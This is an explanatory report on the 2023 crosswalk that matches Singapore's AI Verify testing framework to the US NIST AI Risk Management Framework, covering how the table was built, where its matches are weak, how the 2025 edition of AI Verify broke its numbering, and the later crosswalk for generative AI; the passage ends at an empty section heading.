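# The Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify and the US NIST AI Risk Management Framework

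## What are AI Verify and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

In October 2023, two government agencies, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a three-page table, usually called a crosswalk, that matches their voluntary frameworks for responsible AI. The left-hand column lists the 19 categories of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), and the right-hand column lists the corresponding items of AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems (NIST, 2023). The entries are terse. For example, the entry beside the category GOVERN 5 is "Transparency 1.2.4", and readers need some knowledge of both frameworks to understand either label.

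### AI Verify as it stood in 2023

IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, launched AI Verify in May 2022 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. It was a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features for early users to try and comment on. Ten companies, including Google and Singapore Airlines, had already tested it or given feedback, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). The code became open source on 7 June 2023, according to the *AI Verify Testing Framework* from the AI Verify Foundation, which oversees AI Verify's development.

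AI Verify has two parts, a testing framework and a software toolkit. The framework lists principles, testable criteria and processes against which an organisation checks its own AI system. The toolkit runs the technical tests and records the organisation's answers to the remaining checks. An organisation normally does all this itself on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send its model or data elsewhere, though it may also bring in an outside tester.

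AI Verify does not pass or fail systems. Its design allows for thresholds that a metric ought to reach, but IMDA set none in the first version because AI technologies and testing methods were changing so quickly, according to *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank on data protection. The ministry also said in its launch release that a tested system might still carry risks or biases. A company can therefore complete an AI Verify report even if the results are poor. The report shows its customers or partners, in a standard format, what the company did and how the model performed.

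The 2023 edition was also limited to supervised-learning models, which learn from labelled examples to predict a category (such as whether an applicant will default) or a number. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that the toolkit could not test generative AI or large language models. The foundation addressed this gap only in a later edition.

The principles come from existing international lists, such as those of the EU and the OECD. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the 2022 pilot assessed systems against eight of them. By June 2023, AI Verify had added checks for security, data governance and societal well-being, bringing the total to eleven principles in five groups. The table below follows the definitions in the AI Verify Foundation's *Summary Report Binary Classification Model for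 Credit Risk* (2023), a sample report from the toolkit. The numbers of checks match those in the foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*.

| Group | Principle | Meaning in brief | Process checks | Technical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency on the use of AI | 1. Transparency | People affected by the system receive appropriate information | 8 | No |
| Understanding how models reach decisions | 2. Explainability | The owner can assess which factors led to a decision | 1 | Yes |
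| | 3. Repeatability / reproducibility | The owner or a third party can replicate the results | 15 | No |
| Safety and resilience | 4. Safety | The system does not harm people; the owner has identified and mitigated known risks | 9 | No |
| | 5. Security | The system, its data and its infrastructure have protection against unauthorised access and disruption | 14 | No |
| | 6. Robustness | The system still functions despite attacks or unexpected input | 7 | Yes |
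| Fairness | 7. Fairness | No unintended or inappropriate discrimination | 10 | Yes |
| | 8. Data governance | Good practice on data quality, lineage and compliance | 4 | No |
| Management and oversight | 9. Accountability | Identifiable people and structures answer for the system | 8 | No |
| | 10. Human agency and oversight | Humans keep suitable means of control | 8 | No |
| | 11. Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Beneficial outcomes for people and planet | 1 | No |

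Each principle is divided into testable criteria, and each criterion into one or more processes. In "Transparency 1.2.4", 1 is the principle, 1.2 is the criterion and 1.2.4 is the process. Criterion 1.2 is that the company should, where possible, choose suitable times in the system's life to inform users about the purpose, limitations and risks of its decisions. The fourth of its five processes, 1.2.4, is to consult end users at the earliest stages of development about how the technology works in use and how the company will deploy it. As proof, the checklist specifies external or internal correspondence that documents this communication.

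An item of this sort is a process check, which the company answers with documents or other evidence of what it does. The possible answers are "Yes", "No" and "Not Applicable". A "Yes" means the evidence exists, and a company that answers "No" should give its reasons. The 85 process checks made up by far the larger part of the framework in 2023.

In a technical test, the company runs software on the model itself. In 2023 such tests existed for only three principles (explainability, fairness and robustness). Explainability has both a process check and a technical test, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other. The single process check, 2.1.1, applies to a company that has chosen a model that is hard to explain, and the evidence is a document setting out the rationale, risks and trade-offs. The technical test uses SHAP, a method based on game theory, to calculate how much each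 input contributed to the model's predictions.

The foundation's sample report covers a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The fictitious company behind it answered 32 of the 85 process checks with "Yes", 29 with "No" and 24 with "Not Applicable". For fairness, the company chose gender as the sensitive feature and compared how often the model's predictions of a given outcome were wrong for each group. The gap was 0.04 for one outcome and 0.01 for the other, where 0 would be ideal. For robustness, the toolkit altered the test data in ways meant to change the model's predictions, and the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. For a later version of the software, the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* specifies a "boundary attack", an algorithm that searches for small changes to the inputs that flip the result.

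That is a bad result, but the summary page lists all three technical tests as successfully run, which means only that the software finished. The fall in accuracy comes with a comment that the model may not be robust and suggestions such as adding noise to the training data. The company decides what to do next.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF has a firmer legal origin than AI Verify, but it is no more binding on the companies that use it. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to produce the framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* describes it as voluntary and suitable for any sector, any use of AI and any size of organisation. NIST worked on it for 18 months with organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, and published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* puts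 the number of organisations involved at more than 240. NIST is now revising version 1.0.

The first part of the document is about how to think about AI risk. It includes a list of the characteristics of a trustworthy system, which should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

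Much of this vocabulary overlaps with AI Verify's eleven principles, but the rows of the 2023 crosswalk table come from the second part of the AI RMF, the "Core", which is about what an organisation does.

NIST divides the Core into four top-level functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture through which an organisation handles AI risk in general. In Map, the organisation establishes the context of a particular system, including who will use it and whom it might affect, and should learn enough to decide whether to build or deploy it. In Measure, it analyses and tracks the risks it has identified. In Manage, it allocates effort to those risks, deciding which to treat first, how to respond, and what to do when something goes wrong.

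Each function contains numbered categories, and each category is a sentence describing an outcome. The 19 categories, in shortened form, are these:

| Function | Categories |
|---|---|
| Govern | 1. Policies and processes for AI risk are in place and work; 2. Accountability structures exist and staff have training; 3. Diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility have priority in risk work; 4. Teams have a culture of considering and communicating AI risk; 5. The organisation engages with relevant outside actors; 6. Policies address third-party software, data and supply chains |
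| Map | 1. The context is clear; 2. The system has a categorisation; 3. Capabilities, goals, benefits and costs are clear against benchmarks; 4. Risks and benefits are known for every component, including third-party ones; 5. Impacts on people, organisations and society are known |
| Measure | 1. Suitable methods and metrics are in use; 2. Evaluations cover the trustworthy characteristics; 3. Mechanisms exist to track risks over time; 4. Feedback shows whether the measurement works |
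| Manage | 1. The organisation ranks risks and responds to them; 2. Strategies exist to raise benefits and limit harm; 3. Third-party risks are under management; 4. Plans for response, recovery and communication are documented and under regular review |

The trustworthy characteristics reappear in MEASURE 2, which is one reason that row matters so much for a comparison with AI Verify.

Each category is divided into subcategories, which are narrower outcomes. The outcome for the category GOVERN 1 is that policies and practices for AI risk are in place, transparent and effective. Under GOVERN 1.3, the organisation has a way to determine how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance. GOVERN 1.5 adds continuing monitoring and periodic review, with clear roles and a set frequency. The 2023 crosswalk lists categories but has no separate rows for subcategories.

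NIST publishes a companion called the Playbook, which suggests actions for carrying out the framework. Under Govern, for example, it suggests that organisations establish whistleblower policies for serious concerns about AI systems, decide how often to monitor and audit, and test their incident response plans. The Playbook also has questions that an organisation can answer in writing, such as whether it already has a governance structure that could oversee its use of AI. The framework is voluntary, so an organisation can take up some of these suggestions and ignore the rest.

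### The difference in kind

IMDA and NIST therefore had to match two documents with different purposes. The AI RMF is for structuring risk management across an organisation, while AI Verify is for checking a particular system and the practices around it, and reporting the results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* gives this difference as the reason the table does not pair items one to one.

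A bank with ten credit models that adopted the AI RMF would set up one set of policies and responsibilities under Govern, then work through the other three functions for each model as far as it saw fit. If it adopted AI Verify, it would produce a report on each model it wanted to show to someone. The AI RMF has no testing software and no report template of this kind. Its categories describe outcomes ("Accountability structures are in place") without specifying what evidence would prove them, while AI Verify's items name both an action and the evidence for it.

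The two frameworks differ in scope, but the difference is easy to overstate. In the NIST framework, Map, Measure and Manage can all apply to a single system, while Govern spans the whole organisation. Some of AI Verify's items also reach well beyond any one model. Under item 9.1.2, reproduced in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* (2024), companies that use AI across departments set up a governance committee with members from data science, technology, risk and product, which would fit well under Govern.

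Singapore and NIST also refer to each other's work. In June 2023, AI Verify's item 5.2.1, on security risk assessment, already listed the AI RMF as one of the guidelines a company could follow. NIST's Playbook includes among its resources a self-assessment guide to Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, the earlier guidance that AI Verify built on.

### What a crosswalk is

A crosswalk is a document that lists which parts of one framework correspond to which parts of another. NIST hosts a collection of them, some by private companies such as Microsoft, and the requirements for publishing one are fairly light. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* requires a crosswalk to map the AI RMF to a resource that is free to use online, reflect the AI RMF's contents accurately and contain no advertising. NIST adds that listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other resource or that either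 document fully covers the other. The Singapore crosswalk has more official weight than most in the collection because NIST helped make it, but it is still the same type of document.

An AI Verify report is a company's own account of itself, not a certification, in which an independent body examines a product or an organisation and attests that it meets a standard. The OECD site's article on the 2022 pilot treated certification bodies as part of the AI testing business that Singapore still hoped to develop. If a company uses the crosswalk to relabel its answers with AI RMF categories, the report is still its own account, organised under both frameworks' headings.

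Under mutual recognition, authorities in one country accept assessments made in the other in place of their own, as many countries do for the safety testing of electrical goods. The crosswalk does not provide for this, because neither AI Verify nor the NIST framework ends in an official decision about a system that the other country's government could accept.

Finally, a common standard would be a single text for both countries, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The crosswalk leaves two separate texts, each controlled by its own publisher, and it can go out of date when either publisher makes changes. Some of its numbering is already out of date. Consulting end users early is item 1.2.4 in the crosswalk but item 1.1.5 in the 2025 edition of the *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

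## How does the crosswalk match one framework to the other?

The crosswalk is a table dated 12 October 2023, with no introduction, notes or key. To look up its entries, a reader needs the AI Verify checklist of June 2023, which was the current edition when IMDA and NIST made the table. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) reproduces that checklist in full.

### How to read an entry

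An entry can cite a single process, a whole criterion or a range of criteria. "Accountability 9.1.1" is one process, in which the company adapts its existing structures and rules to cover AI, while "Accountability 9.1" covers all three processes under that criterion. "Safety 4.1–4.6" covers all nine processes under those six criteria. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the table cites a whole section only when all the processes in it are relevant to the NIST outcome, and cites a single process when only that one is relevant.

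Whether the crosswalk cites a criterion or a process often makes no difference, because 46 of AI Verify's 60 criteria contain only one process. For example, GOVERN 1 cites process 3.14.1 and MEASURE 3 cites criterion 3.14, but both refer to the same check on monitoring a live model. The crosswalk also contains at least one apparent error, listing Accountability 9.1.2 twice under MEASURE 4.

On the NIST side, the table lists no subcategories, although the Future of Privacy Forum says it does. This makes the matches less precise. GOVERN 1 has seven subcategories, from managing legal requirements (1.1) to decommissioning systems safely (1.7). AI Verify's criterion 5.7, on disposing of data and models securely, is in the GOVERN 1 row and clearly belongs with 1.7, but other entries in that row are harder to place in a single subcategory. A different crosswalk in NIST's collection, which matches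 the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, lists subcategories and gives GOVERN 1.7 its own row. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, on an international standard for AI impact assessments, also works by category.

### One row in full: third-party risks

The outcome for MANAGE 3 is that the organisation manages the AI risks and benefits that come from third parties. The row has four entries, which expand to eight process checks. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from an outside vendor and wants to use AI Verify to work towards this outcome. Under the 2023 checklist it would do the following:

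| Entry | Process checks | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1 | 1.1.1, 1.1.2 | Adopts an internal policy in line with data protection law; publishes a privacy policy on the system's use of personal data, which could disclose third-party involvement |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | 3.13.1 | Puts together a test set and runs the vendor's model on it to check the vendor's claim about accuracy |
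| Data Governance 8.1–8.3 | 8.1.1, 8.2.1, 8.3.1 | Verifies the quality of the data; keeps a record of where the data came from and how they changed; assesses compliance with regulations or industry standards |
| Accountability 9.5 | 9.5.1, 9.5.2 | Evaluates whether it needs a third-party model at all; tries to find out what data the vendor used, how to assess the model's effectiveness and explainability, and when it performs poorly |

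The four entries fit the category to different degrees. Reproducibility 3.13 and Accountability 9.5 fit well because they are specifically about third-party or "black box" models. The data governance items apply to any data, so they matter here mainly if some of the data come from outside the bank. Transparency 1.1 is the weakest match. Its only link to third parties is one optional line in the privacy policy under 1.1.2. GOVERN 6, the row on policies for third-party risks, cites 1.1.2 without 1.1.1, which seems the better choice.

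A bank could complete all eight checks and still manage the vendor's model badly, because most of the checks concern what the bank learns about the model and the data, and they cover little of what happens once the model is in use. The row omits item 3.14, on monitoring a model after it goes live, and criterion 4.5, on having a fallback when a system fails. Both would matter if the vendor changed or withdrew the model. Criterion 4.5 does appear under GOVERN 6, so a bank that wants all the relevant items has to read several rows together.

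### The pattern across the table

Each NIST category corresponds to between four and eleven AI Verify principles, and a single AI Verify item can appear under several NIST categories. Accountability 9.5, for example, appears under GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3, and under MEASURE 2 as part of a range. Two items each appear under 11 of the 19 categories, more than any others: 1.2.4, on consulting end users early, and 4.3.1, on having the model checked after deployment by a reviewer who knows how the organisation uses it.

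A count of the rows in which each principle appears gives the following:

| AI Verify principle | Govern (6 rows) | Map (5) | Measure (4) | Manage (4) | Total (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Transparency | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Safety | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Fairness | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Human agency and oversight | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Reproducibility | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
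| Robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Data governance | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Explainability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

MEASURE 2 is the only row that draws on all eleven principles, as expected for the category on trustworthy characteristics. It includes 44 of the 85 process checks. The smallest rows, MANAGE 3 and MAP 5, include eight each.

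Explainability has a low total partly because the principle has only one process check. The principle on inclusive growth also has only one, but it appears in eight rows, probably because its check is broader. That check concerns benefits to people, society and the environment in general, so it is easy to place almost anywhere. The explainability check covers only whether the company documents why it chose a model that is hard to explain.

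Together, the rows cover 84 of the 85 process checks. The exception is 5.2.1, on assessing security risks at the start of development. Its omission is odd because it is the check that cites the AI RMF as a guideline a company could follow.

Some rows are very broad, which makes the high coverage less impressive. GOVERN 4 is about whether teams have a culture of considering and communicating AI risk, and its entries include every process under Transparency, Safety and Fairness. One of these is 7.9.1, under which a company adjusts its training data where minorities are underrepresented, for example by oversampling them. That may be good practice, but it is weak evidence about a team's culture. The table contains 113 of the 209 possible pairings between the 19 categories and eleven principles, or 54%, so a reader learns little from seeing a principle and a category paired, and more from the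 item numbers.

### The technical tests

Every crosswalk entry that appears in the 2023 checklist is a process check or a group of process checks. The table leaves out the software tests for explainability, robustness and fairness. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the AI RMF has no technical testing toolkit, so there is nothing equivalent to match the tests to. That is true, but IMDA and NIST matched the process checks to outcomes the checks could help a company reach, rather than to equivalent checks, and they could have matched the tests in the same way.

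The Future of Privacy Forum gives two examples of how the tests could help. The first concerns MEASURE 2.9, under which an organisation explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context. One of NIST's suggested actions is to explain systems by methods such as feature importance, which AI Verify's SHAP test measures. In the AI Verify Foundation's sample report, the test ranks the contributions of eight inputs to a mock credit model, including loan amount, income, gender and race. People still have to interpret such a ranking, and a lender that found gender or race high in it would have good reason to investigate.

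The second example is MEASURE 2.11, under which the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. NIST suggests several metrics, including the statistical parity difference, which is the gap between the rates at which two groups receive a given outcome. If a bank approves 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B, then

statistical parity difference = 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points.

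A value of zero would mean equal approval rates. The sample report contains ten fairness metrics, but none is called "statistical parity difference". The metrics therefore match less closely than the Future of Privacy Forum suggests when it says companies can use AI Verify to test their models on the metrics in NIST's list. The nearest is probably disparate impact, the ratio of the two rates, which is 45 / 60 = 0.75 here and would ideally be 1. The bank can calculate either figure from the same two approval rates, so the mismatch is a small obstacle in practice.

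The choice of metric matters more. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Would default, and the bank approves | 6 of 40 (15%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| All approvals | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Among people who would repay, the model treats both groups the same, and it also does so among people who would default. The gap is therefore zero on the error-rate metrics that compare these percentages, but the statistical parity difference is still 15 points. The bank has to decide which comparison suits its purpose before it can say whether the model is fair. AI Verify's process check 7.3.1 covers this decision, and the crosswalk sensibly places it under MEASURE 1, the category on choosing suitable methods and metrics.

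The Future of Privacy Forum gives no example for the robustness test. The test would fit naturally under MEASURE 2.7, which covers evaluating security and resilience.

### Organisational Considerations

Six entries in the table, numbered 12.1 to 12.6 under the heading "Organisational Considerations", have no counterpart in the June 2023 checklist, which ends at item 11.1.1. In January 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024), which prints the wording of the other entries, still marked all six as "[In development]".

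The items reappear in June 2024, with 12.7 added but 12.6 absent, in the AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001. Their wording is missing there too, but the ISO controls listed beside them suggest what they covered. Item 12.1 is matched to the controls on documenting resources, such as data, tools, computing and staff. Item 12.2 is matched to responsible and intended use, 12.3 to 12.5 to the system's life cycle, and 12.7 to the organisation's AI policy. Item 12.4 is also matched to the controls on roles and the reporting of concerns.

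IMDA may have added these items to fill gaps that the mapping had exposed, but this is a guess, because neither the crosswalk nor the Future of Privacy Forum's explanation of it gives a reason for them. The evidence is circumstantial. Each of the six appears exactly once, and their numbers follow the order of the NIST rows (GOVERN 1, MAP 1, MAP 2, MAP 5, MEASURE 3, MANAGE 2), as if someone had worked down the NIST list and added an item wherever AI Verify fell short. Item 12.1 would also fit a real gap. Under GOVERN 1.6, an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems and resources it according to its risk priorities, and the 2023 checklist has no process check for such an inventory.

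*AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, 2025) kept the eleven principles but dropped the new heading, section 12. At least some of that section's content seems to have moved. Outcome 9.12, under Accountability, covers an inventory of AI systems, properly resourced "according to organizational risk priorities", a phrase that also occurs in NIST's GOVERN 1.6. The outcome was very likely written with reference to the NIST text.

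### What the method leaves out

Little is public about how IMDA and NIST decided what counted as a match. The Future of Privacy Forum, citing unnamed insiders, reports that NIST was organising public working groups for the AI RMF when Singapore released AI Verify in 2022, and that the two agencies then began working together. It adds that they compared the frameworks down to the individual elements of AI Verify. It does not give the criteria they used or explain how they settled doubtful cases.

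NIST was writing down a method for this kind of work at about the same time. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, known as NIST IR 8477, came out as a draft in August 2023 (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2023) and in final form the following February (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024). It describes four ready-made styles of mapping. The last column below is only an illustration of how the match between Accountability 9.5 and MANAGE 3 might look in each style, since IMDA and NIST recorded no such judgements.

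| Style | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | That two items are related | 9.5 and MANAGE 3 |
| Supportive | Whether one item helps to achieve the other, means the same or contradicts it; optionally, whether the help is one possible way, an essential part or a prerequisite | 9.5 supports MANAGE 3, as an essential part |
| Set theory | Whether one item contains, equals or overlaps with the other, judged by wording, meaning or results | 9.5 is a subset of MANAGE 3, judged by meaning |
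| Structural | Which item is the parent of which in a hierarchy | None, as the two items belong to separate hierarchies |

The Singapore table is a concept crosswalk, the least informative of these styles for comparing two documents. Scarfone and colleagues consider it suitable when the items are of different kinds and only weakly related, when few resources are available, or as a first draft of something more detailed. They warn that it depends heavily on a written use case, because readers have no other guide to what each match means. The use case should state who the mapping is for, why they would want it, what kinds of items it connects, in which direction it runs (where this is not obvious) and how exhaustive it is. The 2023 table includes none of this, but the later crosswalk for generative AI opens with a short statement of what each framework is for (NIST (2025)).

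The largest omission is the rationale for each match, which Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to document. A rationale would help with GOVERN 3, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. Its entries include 9.1.2, on setting up a governance committee with members from several departments, which clearly fits because NIST's idea of a diverse team includes a range of disciplines. They also include 10.2.3, on detecting inputs that are unlike the training data. The reason may be that such inputs often come from people whom the data represent poorly, but a reader can only speculate. The table also doesn't indicate that the first match is much stronger than the second.

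Gaps are hard to see for a similar reason. Every category has at least four principles beside it, which can give the impression that AI Verify covers the whole AI RMF, and the table has no way to mark a category as partly covered. Rows for subcategories would at least have shown that coverage of the inventory in GOVERN 1.6 depended on an item that did not yet exist.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships in most cases, because including indirect or tenuous ones makes a mapping too large to be useful. By that standard, the 54% figure shows that IMDA and NIST included too much.

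IMDA and NIST were not obliged to follow the advice in NIST IR 8477, which applies to mappings of NIST's cybersecurity and privacy publications. Those mappings go through a separate submission programme. In October 2023 the document was also still a draft, and its comment period had closed six days before the date on the table. NIST's AI staff check AI RMF crosswalks against a shorter list of requirements before posting them. Comparing the table with the advice is still useful for judging what the table can do and how much work a better one would take. Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a simple crosswalk by deleting the extra information. To turn this crosswalk into a detailed mapping, IMDA and NIST would have to re-examine all 113 pairings of category and principle, and in many cases the individual processes as well.

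## How far does the crosswalk make the two frameworks interoperable?

When the two countries published the crosswalk in October 2023, Singapore's government presented interoperability as already achieved. According to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), a release from what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, companies would understand both frameworks better and spend less on compliance. The AI Verify Foundation added that companies could use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks.

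NIST states that listing a crosswalk on its page implies neither endorsement nor full coverage. This notice applies to every crosswalk listed, including those NIST provided itself, so it isn't a criticism of the Singapore table. It does limit what "interoperable" can mean. Work on AI Verify can count towards the aims of the AI RMF, but a company that has completed AI Verify still hasn't completed the AI RMF.

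The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was more enthusiastic. Its *Explaining the Crosswalk* argues that the table shows governments can find a common language for frameworks that look quite different, even while AI rules diverge around the world. That seems right, since two agencies compared their documents item by item and agreed on a result. But FPF goes too far in suggesting that the table prepares the way for companies to use the frameworks interchangeably. West, Hubbard and Friedman, in a comparison for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, describe AI Verify, the AI RMF and similar frameworks as complementary. Complementary frameworks are worth using together, which is a reason not to substitute one for the other.

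### What a company can and cannot do with the table

The crosswalk is most clearly useful for reusing evidence. If a company has set up an AI governance committee and kept the documents that AI Verify's item 9.1.2 requires, it can file them under eight of the 19 NIST categories, each of which lists that item, alone or as part of a criterion. The crosswalk also helps with planning. For example, a company starting on GOVERN 6, the category on policies for third-party risks, can look up which AI Verify checks to read first.

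Reuse in the other direction is harder. A US company with an AI RMF programme might want an AI Verify report for a customer in Singapore. It could go through the categories it has worked on to see which checks its existing documents might satisfy, but the AI RMF does not specify what evidence a company should keep, so those documents may not be the ones AI Verify requires. The company would also have to run the technical tests, which the 2023 table leaves out.

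A company can't assume that it has met a NIST outcome just because the crosswalk lists AI Verify items beside it. The crosswalk lists eight checks beside MAP 5, which covers the system's impacts on people and society. In the foundation's sample report on a credit model, the fictitious lender answered "Yes" to fewer than half of them. It had not, for example, consulted affected communities about the right definition of fairness. Its AI Verify report was still complete. Even eight "Yes" answers would only be evidence towards MAP 5, and someone would have to judge whether the company understood the impacts.

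A company also cannot use the table to claim conformity with the AI RMF, because neither framework has a pass mark, and the table gives it no legal recognition in either country. The AI Verify Foundation obscured this in May 2025, when it announced that mapping the frameworks would make it easier for businesses to meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries". Neither framework imposes obligations. A company may have duties under other laws, such as data protection law, and some of its AI Verify documents may help it meet them, but the crosswalk does not cover those laws.

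### Is there evidence of lower costs?

The claim about costs is still a forecast. Neither the ministry's release nor the foundation's announcements of the 2023 and 2025 crosswalks give a figure for savings or name a company that used a crosswalk to work with both frameworks. The AI Verify Foundation has invited organisations to try this and share their experience. Its questions cover their background, the model they tested, how the testing went and what they learned. None is about the AI RMF or money, so the answers may not show whether using a crosswalk saves money.

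The crosswalk probably saves a compliance team a little time, because the team does not have to work out which items correspond. Writing policies, testing models and keeping records takes more time, and a company has to do that work with or without a crosswalk. A competent team would also notice without help that one set of committee documents can serve both frameworks.

### The 2025 edition of AI Verify

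On 29 May 2025, IMDA released a new edition of the testing framework that also covers generative AI. It has 107 process checks, up from 85, and five technical tests, up from three.

The new edition broke most of the references in the 2023 crosswalk. In 2023 the technical tests had no item numbers of their own. In 2025 IMDA numbered them and put them at the start of their sections, which pushed the other items down. Under Safety, for example, the new first item is a test for harmful output, so all six 2023 criteria are now one number higher. IMDA also moved some items to other sections.

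The row for MANAGE 3, on third-party risks, shows the effect:

| 2023 entry | Subject in 2023 | Subject of the same number in 2025 | Where the 2023 subject is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1 | Data protection law and privacy policy | Informing users about the AI system | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | Checking a vendor's claim about accuracy | No such item | 3.12 |
| Data Governance 8.1–8.3 | Data quality, origin and compliance | The same, in more detail | 8.1–8.3 |
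| Accountability 9.5 | Whether a third-party model is suitable | Internal roles and responsibilities | 9.9 |

Only one of the four entries still leads to the right item. Accountability 9.5 is the most likely to mislead, because in the new edition that number belongs to a sensible item on governance, and a reader may not notice that it has nothing to do with vendors. A reader who looks for 3.13 will find nothing and realise that something is wrong. Security 5.7, in the GOVERN 1 row, has the same problem as 9.5. It used to cover the secure disposal of data and models, and now covers securing the environment in which a live system runs.

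The crosswalk cites 1.2.4, 3.13, 3.14, 4.5.4, 7.4.2, 9.1.2, 9.1.3, 10.1.2, 10.2.3 and 12.1 to 12.6, but the 2025 edition has no items with those numbers. At least one of them appears in 16 of the crosswalk's 19 rows. The numbers in the other three rows (GOVERN 2, GOVERN 4 and MANAGE 1) all still exist, but some now refer to different subjects. A company should therefore use the 2023 crosswalk only with the June 2023 checklist, or match every number to the 2025 edition by hand. It should also record which version of AI Verify it used, because in November 2026 the AI Verify Foundation's online checklist had 15 transparency checks and six on societal and environmental well-being, while the PDF of the 2025 edition has 13 and two.

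In substance, though, the new edition brought the frameworks closer. IMDA took some of its new outcomes almost word for word from the AI RMF. Outcome 9.2, on understanding a system's purpose and setting, repeats much of NIST's MAP 1.1, and outcome 4.10, on the scientific soundness of testing, repeats MAP 2.3. When an outcome is worded the same way in both frameworks, a company can be much more confident that the same work will satisfy both. The shared wording probably did more for interoperability than the original table, even though the new edition's numbering made that table harder to use.

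### The crosswalk for generative AI

On the day of the new edition, IMDA released a second crosswalk, which matches AI Verify to NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the AI RMF that lists suggested actions for generative AI. IMDA and NIST did not update the 2023 table.

The new table is much more precise than the 2023 one because it matches individual actions instead of whole categories. It lists 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. About three-quarters are matched to a single AI Verify item and none to more than four, whereas one row of the 2023 table included 44 process checks.

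Each action has a code. For instance, GV-1.7-002 is the second action under the subcategory GOVERN 1.7, which covers shutting systems down safely. In it, NIST suggests that an organisation consider matters such as data retention, data leaks and users' emotional attachment to the system. The crosswalk maps this action to AI Verify items 5.14.1, on the secure disposal of data and models, and 9.4.1, under which a company writes a manual for deactivating a model. The manual takes account of data security, retention and leakage, and of users' dependency on the model. A company that did the work for 9.4.1 would have done most of what NIST suggests in GV-1.7-002.

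The table also lists technical tests beside eleven of the actions, all under Measure. The test is usually 4.1.1, in which a company runs benchmarks and has testers try to provoke harmful output. FPF said the 2023 table left out tests because the AI RMF had no testing toolkit. The framework still has none, so the lack of one was not a real obstacle.

Other features of the table are less satisfactory:

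- **Broad items.** Accountability 9.10.1, on getting feedback from people outside the development team, appears beside 19 different actions. It contains seven steps, from planning outreach to developing metrics, but a company gives one answer for all of them. A "Yes" therefore reveals little about which of the 19 actions the company has taken.
- **Human oversight.** The only item from this principle is 10.3.2, on passing uncertain cases to a person and monitoring when people override the system. The table omits 10.3.1, on defining the human's role in controlling the system, although it would fit naturally under GOVERN 3.2, the subcategory on roles in overseeing AI.
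- **Reproducibility.** No item from this principle appears at all. This is partly a result of the reorganisation. The 2023 checklist had items on data quality and origin under both Reproducibility and Data Governance, and the 2025 edition drops the Reproducibility ones. It also moves the monitoring of live models to Robustness. The table often cites the Data Governance and Robustness items on these subjects, but it has no place for the remaining Reproducibility checks, such as keeping track of model versions.
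- **Items for other kinds of AI.** Four actions cite Fairness 7.6.1 or 7.7.1, which the 2025 edition marks as applying to traditional AI only. A company with a chatbot could reasonably skip both.

The second crosswalk does not replace the first, because NIST wrote its actions for generative AI and they fall under only 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. A bank with an ordinary credit-scoring model can use the table as a rough guide to the new numbers, but there is no official crosswalk between the full AI RMF and the 2025 edition of AI Verify.

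### The revision of the AI RMF

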